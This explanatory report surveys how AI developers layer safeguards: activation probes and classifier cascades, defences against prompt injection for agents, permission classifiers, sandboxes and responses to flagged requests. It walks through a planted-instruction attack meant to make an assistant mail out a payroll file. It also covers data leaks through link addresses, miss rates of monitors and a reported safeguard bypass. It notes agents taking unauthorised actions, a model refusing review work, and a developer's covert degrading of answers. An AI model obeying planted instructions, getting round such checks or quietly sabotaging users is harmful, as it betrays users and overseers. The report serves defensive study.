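
Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the two classifiers from their first cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. None came from testers whose work had gone into the training data, and all three were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The attack success rate was about 1.4% with the probe, lower than with the smaller classifier and almost as low as with the one built from Haiku 4.5. However, the testers had not designed their attacks to beat the probe, and the test counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came late in the answer.

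The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. In a first stage, these extra flags mostly add computing time, but they would be a serious fault in a check whose flags led straight to refusals.

The probe also improved the final verdict. Averaging its logit with that of the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This combination also beat the average of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes. When they ranked the attacks by score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

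Agreement over all 7,000 exchanges is only indirect evidence about the few attacks that both checks miss, but the better result from combining the checks supports the same conclusion. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's refusals on biological topics separately from its outside classifiers, so that their failures will be less correlated.

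In Anthropic's finished system, the probe follows every exchange as Claude writes. When its score crosses a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 4. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.75, and if it gives −8, the final score is −1.4. The classifier can therefore clear an exchange that the probe flagged, but only with a strongly negative score. Exchanges that the probe scores as harmless never reach the classifier.

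The table shows how much compute each system's safeguards used, with the original pair of separate input and output classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Change from the previous system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | – |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 1.5 times as expensive |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5.4 times cheaper |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 7.9 times cheaper |

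The last system uses about 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving comes from the newer Haiku-based classifier and improvements to the software that runs it. Together, these had already cut compute to a third of what the previous classifier used. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the first cascade itself. The cost formula predicts 2.3, so the published figures, which are rounded, are slightly inconsistent. Depending on which figure is right, adding the probe and escalating only 5.5% of traffic uses about 14 to 18 times less compute than running the newer classifier on everything.

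Cunningham and colleagues achieved a hundredfold saving over the Haiku-based classifier on their set of red-team attacks and other exchanges about dangerous weapons. This implies that only about 1% of the work went to the second stage. The 5.5% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded its classifications of real traffic without acting on them, so it is the better guide to what an operator would pay. If the original pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, the new system would add about 0.8%.

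The paper's abstract has two versions that describe different systems. The version on the conference's poster page gives the 5.4-fold saving from the cascade of two classifiers, while the one in the published proceedings gives the 40-fold saving from the system with the probe.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google also now runs probes on public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind experiments that informed them. The probes in those experiments read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and judged only prompts, not answers.

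Google's cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the system clears the prompt. If it is above the upper one, the system flags the prompt without a second check. For scores in between, a general-purpose Gemini model with written instructions decides. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends even the most suspicious exchanges to the second stage. Google's design saves that step, but if the probe gives a harmless prompt a score above the upper threshold, no later stage can correct the false positive.

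The lowest overall error came from referring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Referring more increased the error, presumably because Flash was less reliable than the probe on prompts that the probe scored very high or very low. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Referring 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, according to the cost formula, so the one-fiftieth figure probably belongs to a setting that refers only about 2%. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the best setting is uncertain.

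The researchers' main problem was prompt length. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but tested them on prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. Each test prompt was mostly code, and in the harmful cases the researchers had put a request for help with an attack before, after or partway through the code.

| Check | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Overall weighted error |
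|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

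The simplest probe averages over every token in the prompt. A harmful request of a few dozen words barely changes an average over a million tokens, so this probe missed nearly all such requests. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem, but a single high score in a long, harmless prompt can then cause a false alarm. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average, but when trained only on short prompts, it still missed most of the harmful requests. The version that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests calculates this weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and then takes the highest result. It avoided both kinds of failure without any long prompts in its training data.

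The overall error in the last column depends heavily on how the researchers weighted each kind of mistake. They counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false positive on a harmless security question. That weighting is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it can hide a high rate of missed attacks. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and still had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model that missed 55% of them.

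It is unclear whether these results apply to Anthropic's probe, which is also linear and uses a moving average on live traffic. Google trained its linear probe without Anthropic's smoothing or softmax weights, so the 75% false-positive rate may not apply. But Cunningham and colleagues truncated the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens. The average prompt was almost that long in the sample of Claude traffic used for the first system's cost estimate, so many real exchanges are probably longer than any in those tests.

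A cascade also can't make up for every weakness in its probe. When an AI model rewrote short harmful requests as stories, the chosen Google probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Flash can catch a prompt that the probe misses only if the probe's score is uncertain enough for the cascade to refer it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

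### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

As of September 2026, the first stage of OpenAI's cascade for GPT-6 Astra checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. It uses several topic classifiers, some of which read activations, while others are updated versions of the classifiers OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. If any of them flags the conversation, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

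| | First stage | What it escalates | Second stage | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Linear probe on the whole exchange | Anything above one threshold | Classifier built from Haiku 4.5 | Weighted average of the two scores |
| Google, tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attention probe on the prompt | Scores between two thresholds | General-purpose Gemini model with instructions | Probe for extreme scores, Gemini for the rest |
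| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Topic classifiers, some reading activations | Anything on the covered topics | Reasoning model with a list of threats | The reasoning model |

Recognising that a conversation is about viruses is usually easier than judging whether it is dangerous, so a topic filter may miss fewer dangerous conversations. Letting any one classifier escalate a conversation also reduces misses. But the escalation rate e then depends on what people talk about, even when it is harmless. A general chatbot may escalate only a small share of its traffic, while a service for biology students would escalate nearly every conversation. The cascade would then cost slightly more than running the reasoning model on everything, since e would be close to 1 and the operator would still pay for the filter.

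For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When they find any, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false flag at this stage only delays the answer. OpenAI monitors its own staff's AI agents in a similar order. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity and then an agent that investigates it.

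Activation patterns differ between models, so each probe has to be trained for the model it reads. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. If an operator replaces the model, a text classifier can keep working, but a probe must be retrained. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a business that uses a closed model through its developer's service can add its own text classifier but must rely on the developer for a probe.

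## Checking what an agent reads and does

An agent can do serious harm without producing any harmful text. Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant to find a contact address on a supplier's website and email the order form there. Someone has planted instructions on the page for AI assistants to forward the shop's payroll file to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it sends a short, polite email with the file attached. The manager may send almost the same email to an accountant every month, so a classifier that reads only the email has no reason to flag it.

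Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions, but they still follow some. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with about 272,000 such attacks. All 13 leading models followed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Much of the evidence on defences comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that puts an agent in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and testers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Software then checks the final state of the simulated accounts and files to measure the share of tasks completed, called utility, and the attack success rate. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so the two numbers are informative only together.

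### Detecting planted instructions

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes three detectors that Meta uses in production and has released as open source. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that scans text for jailbreaks. Agent Alignment Checks uses a model to check the agent's reasoning for signs of planted instructions or a departure from the user's goal. CodeShield analyses the agent's code to catch anything insecure or dangerous before it runs.

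In the payroll example, PromptGuard 2 might flag the planted paragraph when the page arrives. If it doesn't, the alignment check might still catch the agent planning to open the payroll file, which has nothing to do with the order. CodeShield wouldn't help, because the agent can send an email without writing code. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the alignment check stops indirect injections better than earlier approaches, though they call it experimental.

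OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of filters on incoming text. The most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine business email and worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect false claims, often without any information about the business.

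Checking an agent's actions can be easier than checking what it reads, because the check can compare the actions with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, does both in "auto mode". A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning for the agent if it finds a likely injection. A separate classifier reviews the agent's proposed actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results.

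If the shop's assistant worked this way, the classifier would receive a request to send an order form and a tool call that attaches the payroll file. The mismatch is plain, and the planted paragraph can't stop the classifier from flagging it because the classifier never receives the supplier's page. For the same reason, the classifier can't determine whether an email address came from that page or from somewhere else.

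OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a second agent reviews risky actions, and the material it receives typically includes tool results. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the address is on the supplier's page, but it could also be misled by the planted paragraph.

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026 on 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

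The test can't show how much auto mode helps, because even without it the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them to get past either product's checks.

### Permission rules and sandboxes

A permission rule is a condition that ordinary software checks before a tool runs. For example, the shop could let the email tool attach files only from a folder called Orders. The payroll file is in another folder, so the tool would not attach it, however persuasive the planted paragraph was. This protection works as long as all email goes through that tool and the agent can't copy the payroll file into Orders first.

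Such a rule doesn't check why the agent is making a permitted call. A planted instruction could still get the assistant to send a stranger another customer's order form, because the form is in a permitted folder.

Good rules can block most attacks without making an agent much less useful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, a system that enforces rules on tool use. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. With attacks, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because an agent that couldn't follow the planted instruction went back to the user's task. However, AgentDojo's tools and tasks are known in advance, and rules are harder to write for an assistant that might receive any request.

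A sandbox restricts everything a program does, not just its use of one tool. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex runs without network access by default, and that on a user's own computer the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. A hijacked agent could still damage that folder, but it couldn't send the files anywhere.

The shop's assistant couldn't do its job under those defaults, since it has to open a website and send an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can get the assistant to send out private data in a plausible message.

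An agent can leak data even if it is only allowed to open web pages. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the whole web address to the site, and that an attacker can get an agent to put private information in that address. ChatGPT therefore checks whether a link would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation. If it would, ChatGPT either asks the user to confirm or blocks the link.

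Sandboxes remain useful because they don't rely on a model's judgement. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which Claude Code's auto mode let a malicious program start, then blocked the agent's command to stop it. The researcher who found the problem said that agents likely to attract attackers are safe only in a sandbox, and Willison (2026) agreed. The researcher also advised restricting network access and keeping passwords and personal folders out of the agent's reach.

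### Approval by people and by classifiers

Some actions are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden, so the system has to ask for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

People who get that many requests stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To find out how many dangerous commands get through this way, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

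The testers had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so the real gap may be smaller. Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its paid plans. Its *Permission modes* documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code.

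Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. It first applies any rules the user has written to forbid an action or require a prompt. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review. The classifier checks the remaining actions in two stages, starting with a quick yes-or-no check, followed by a stage that reasons before deciding. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second brought that down to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff.

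Outside researchers have found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. *Measuring the Permission Gate* had earlier used the same tasks to test only Claude Code's auto mode. besthub.dev summarises those earlier results in *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

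| Product and test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions approved | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real use by Anthropic staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (OpenAI) | 9.7% | – |
| Codex, artificial prompt injections (OpenAI) | 0.7% | – |
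| Claude Code, *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the rate to 9.8%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

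The outside tests are much harder because their requests are deliberately vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 unauthorised actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer might have approved many of them too. These figures therefore measure how the checks handle unclear permission, not how often they miss a prompt injection.

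Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. The share of unauthorised actions approved fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. Each product blocked only 2–3% of authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the clearer requests, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

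Using a stronger model as the checker helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code approved slightly more unauthorised actions with one. Claude Code approved only one of 24 unauthorised actions, down from ten, but this was because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do the second-stage review at all, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions on AgentDojo tasks, up from 23.

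Anthropic found a similar problem in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Codex sometimes makes a different mistake. Even with clear rules, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it assessed the possible harm as small.

Hiding tool results from the checker keeps planted text away from it, but can also deprive it of facts it needs. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name is in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as checkers, using the same instructions for each. Given clear rules, the models approved 60% of unauthorised cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

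### Fixing the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models and has ordinary software carry out the plan, so it doesn't have to recognise planted instructions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and extends it.

The first model, the planner, reads the user's request but never the web page. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the shop manager's request, the plan might be:

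```
page = read_web_page("the supplier's website")
address = ask_second_model("Find the contact address", page)
send_email(to=address, attachment="order-form.pdf")
```

A program called an interpreter runs the plan one line at a time. It fetches the page and labels it with its source and who may read it. On the second line, it gives the page to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. Even if the planted paragraph fools this model completely, the worst the model can do is return the wrong address. It can't add a line to the plan, and none of the existing lines mentions the payroll file.

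The attacker could still use that wrong address to receive the order form. To prevent this, CaMeL labels the address as coming from the web page, and anything the plan derives from it should inherit that label. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool call and its labels and then allows or denies the call. If the shop's policy lets files go only to addresses that the user supplied, the interpreter blocks the email.

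Unfortunately, the policy would also block the email if the page were legitimate. The manager asked the assistant to get the address from the website, and the policy forbids that.

### What the guarantee depends on

A detector only lowers the chance that a planted instruction gets through. If it catches 99% of them and 10,000 assistants read the page, about 100 assistants still receive the instruction without warning. The attacker can also keep rewording the paragraph until it works more often. CaMeL protects the payroll file from the planted paragraph in all 10,000 cases, however the paragraph is worded, because the file isn't in the plan.

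*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states this guarantee more precisely. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't create a new one. This holds even without policies, which are needed only to control the data passed to each tool.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how much each part contributes. They sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack by whether a normal plan for the task could also carry out the attack. In 97 pairings it couldn't, so fixing the plan in advance should be enough. In the other 47, as with the swapped address, the attacker only needs to change a value.

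The guarantee depends on what is in the user's request and how CaMeL is set up. CaMeL treats the request as trusted, so if the manager pastes the planted paragraph into it, the planner will treat it as an instruction. CaMeL also treats the output of some tools as trusted. Whoever sets it up has to decide which tools those are, label the output of the others correctly, and write a suitable policy for each risky action.

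The plan must also leave the decisions to the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the planner wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The guarantee technically held because every branch was in the plan from the start, but with the policies turned off, the attacker could use any of the tools.

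CaMeL's interpreter has to track every route by which information can travel, and Garby and colleagues found some that it misses. Suppose a plan starts with a note that reads "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change, so the note keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text can also remove the value's label. There is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's tracking is complete. Because the defence doesn't depend on chance, an attack that exploits a gap in the tracking may work every time.

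Even a perfect CaMeL would leave some problems unsolved. If the manager had asked only for the supplier's delivery times, the planted text could make the second model report false ones, and no policy on tool calls would correct them. The policies also check one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to requirements such as "close every ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan against such rules before any of it runs.

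### How many tasks separation costs

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests have been less favourable. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of tasks. With its policies turned off, it completed 67–71%. The rerun covered only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% figure is wide, from about 11% to 64%.

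Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. In another 22, the planner wrote a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A better model might fix those failures. Most of the remaining 26 came from CaMeL's policies, and a better model wouldn't necessarily help with them.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two other ways of controlling where data can go. One tracks each value's origin, and the other, from a system called FIDES, uses labels for both trust and secrecy. The table compares the results, but only comparisons within a row are reliable because the tests used different models and tasks.

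| Defence on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's permission rules | 79.4% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL, as first published | 84% | 77% | – |
| CaMeL's policies, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Tracking each value's origin | 83.7% | 62.5% | Below 1% |
| FIDES labels | 83.7% | 33.2% | Below 1% |

This drawback seems partly unavoidable, because many useful tasks require acting on untrusted information. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori whose planner can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable before reading any of them. In the shop example, the planner could accept whatever address the supplier's page gives, and the agent would then send the order form. If the planted text had changed the address, the form would go to the attacker, but the payroll file would still be safe.

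With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of any defence based on where data comes from, because the agent did what the user asked.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser form of separation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that checks each action against the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Chrome's main model still reads web pages while deciding what to do next, so a planted instruction can change its plan. Chrome then relies on the second model to detect that an action no longer fits the user's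 goal, which is not guaranteed.

Chrome also limits the agent to a list of websites during a task. The browser enforces the list strictly, but a model helps decide which sites go on it. If the shop's assistant sent its email through a webmail site, that site would have to be on the list, and the assistant could send the payroll file out through it. Chrome's last defence is to ask the user. Parker reports that the agent tries to pause before it sends a message or makes a payment, and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same requirement for high-stakes actions in business use.

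Such a request may get more attention than a coding agent's constant prompts. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of requests to approve a plan.

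## What happens when a request is flagged or the layer fails

When a check raises a flag, the system can ask the user, refuse, stop partway through an answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or carry on and keep a record. The same classifier at the same threshold can be a serious obstacle or barely noticeable, depending on this choice. The choice also affects how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

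| Response | What it costs a harmless user | What it tells an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The answer | That a check flagged the request, and often which one |
| Cut off the answer | The rest of the answer, or a half-finished task | Roughly where the answer became a problem |
| Reroute to a weaker model, with a notice | Some quality | The same as a refusal |
| Weaken the answer silently | Some quality, and the chance to find out why | Little, unless the attacker can test the answer |
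| Ask for confirmation | Time and attention | That the action counts as risky |
| Allow and record | Some privacy | Nothing at the time |
| Give verified users wider access | Paperwork, waiting and some privacy | What an applicant has to prove |

### What each response costs

A refusal from Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, usually includes a label for the policy area that triggered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and a general category. Developers can use the label to explain the refusal to customers, but attackers can also use it to learn which classifier to work around.

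Anthropic now charges for some refused requests in order to make repeated attempts more expensive. When Fable 5 launched, a request refused before any output was free, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic now bills for these refusals when they concern biology, AI development or reasoning extraction, where it finds few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals are still free, so security staff don't pay for the classifier's mistakes. The charge is small for short prompts. At the current Fable price of $8 per million input tokens, 1,000 refused prompts of 400 tokens each would cost $3.20.

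Software can also mishandle refusals. The API marks them as successful responses, so a program that checks only for errors may treat an empty refusal as an answer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that the model refuses far more often than earlier Claude models and tells developers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome.

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer still pays for the text already produced. Anthropic advises discarding that text, but an attacker can keep it. If the model was acting as an agent, it may already have changed some files but not others.

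Rerouting gives a harmless user something useful, but in Anthropic's apps the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that switching back may trigger the same check again, because the original message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and saved memories, so something the user never typed may cause a flag. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

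A benchmark of scientific tasks for agents gives a rough idea of the average loss in quality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and that Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where those safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point loss is small, but it falls on a few kinds of work, so a virologist might lose the stronger model for most of the day while an accountant might never notice a change.

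Rerouting a flagged request to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't do the harm either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the original fallback for Fable 5, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. But those tests used a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus, so they don't show how much help an attacker could get from the service most people use, where Opus answers those requests.

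Asking for confirmation helps when the user is the likely victim, as with the shop manager's payroll file. It can also catch honest mistakes. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a service in which Mythos suggests software repairs and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. Confirmation does not stop a user who wants the harmful result, since that person will say yes.

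Allowing and recording a request doesn't interrupt the user, but harm may occur before anyone reads the record. The operator must also keep the conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, and says it uses the data only for safety purposes.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Since April, it had limited an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These organisations used it to secure important software under Project Glasswing.

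Fable 5, the version for everyone, was announced with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

The biology classifier was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and planned to narrow the safeguard later.

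Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate scheme for biology researchers, which would remove the same model's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

### The argument over silent safeguards

The launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic had described in the model's 319-page system card (a report on its abilities and safety tests). If a user asked for help developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the computer systems that train them, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

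According to the system card, Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add numbers to the model's activations to shift its behaviour, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The next day, the company told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

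*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic explains why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

A visible flag lets an attacker see whether each attempt was caught, and an operator may have to accept more false positives to withstand that kind of testing. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the visible version.

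But hiding the flag works less well when the user can test the answer. Suppose Fable gives deliberately weakened code for training a model to two users, a competitor's engineer who is knowingly breaking Anthropic's terms and a student whom the classifier has wrongly flagged. Both can run the code and find that it performs badly. The engineer has good reason to suspect interference and may try another model, while the student is more likely to spend a week looking for a mistake in their own work.

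Hidden flags also make a classifier harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks so that it can narrow its safeguards, but they can't report blocks they don't know about. Although the policy affected few requests, anyone working on AI who got a poor answer could reasonably wonder whether it was deliberate.

Later evidence suggests that a visible safeguard can also be fairly narrow. By September 2026, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That ranking doesn't show that the rate was low in absolute terms, but Anthropic was confident enough to charge users for refusals in that category.

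Some critics objected to the restriction itself, which the reversal left in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Telling users about the limit doesn't address the objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else's use. He said this would increase Anthropic's power over the field.

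### Export controls and the return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they connected, so it turned both models off for everyone.

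The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, says the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a widely used model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

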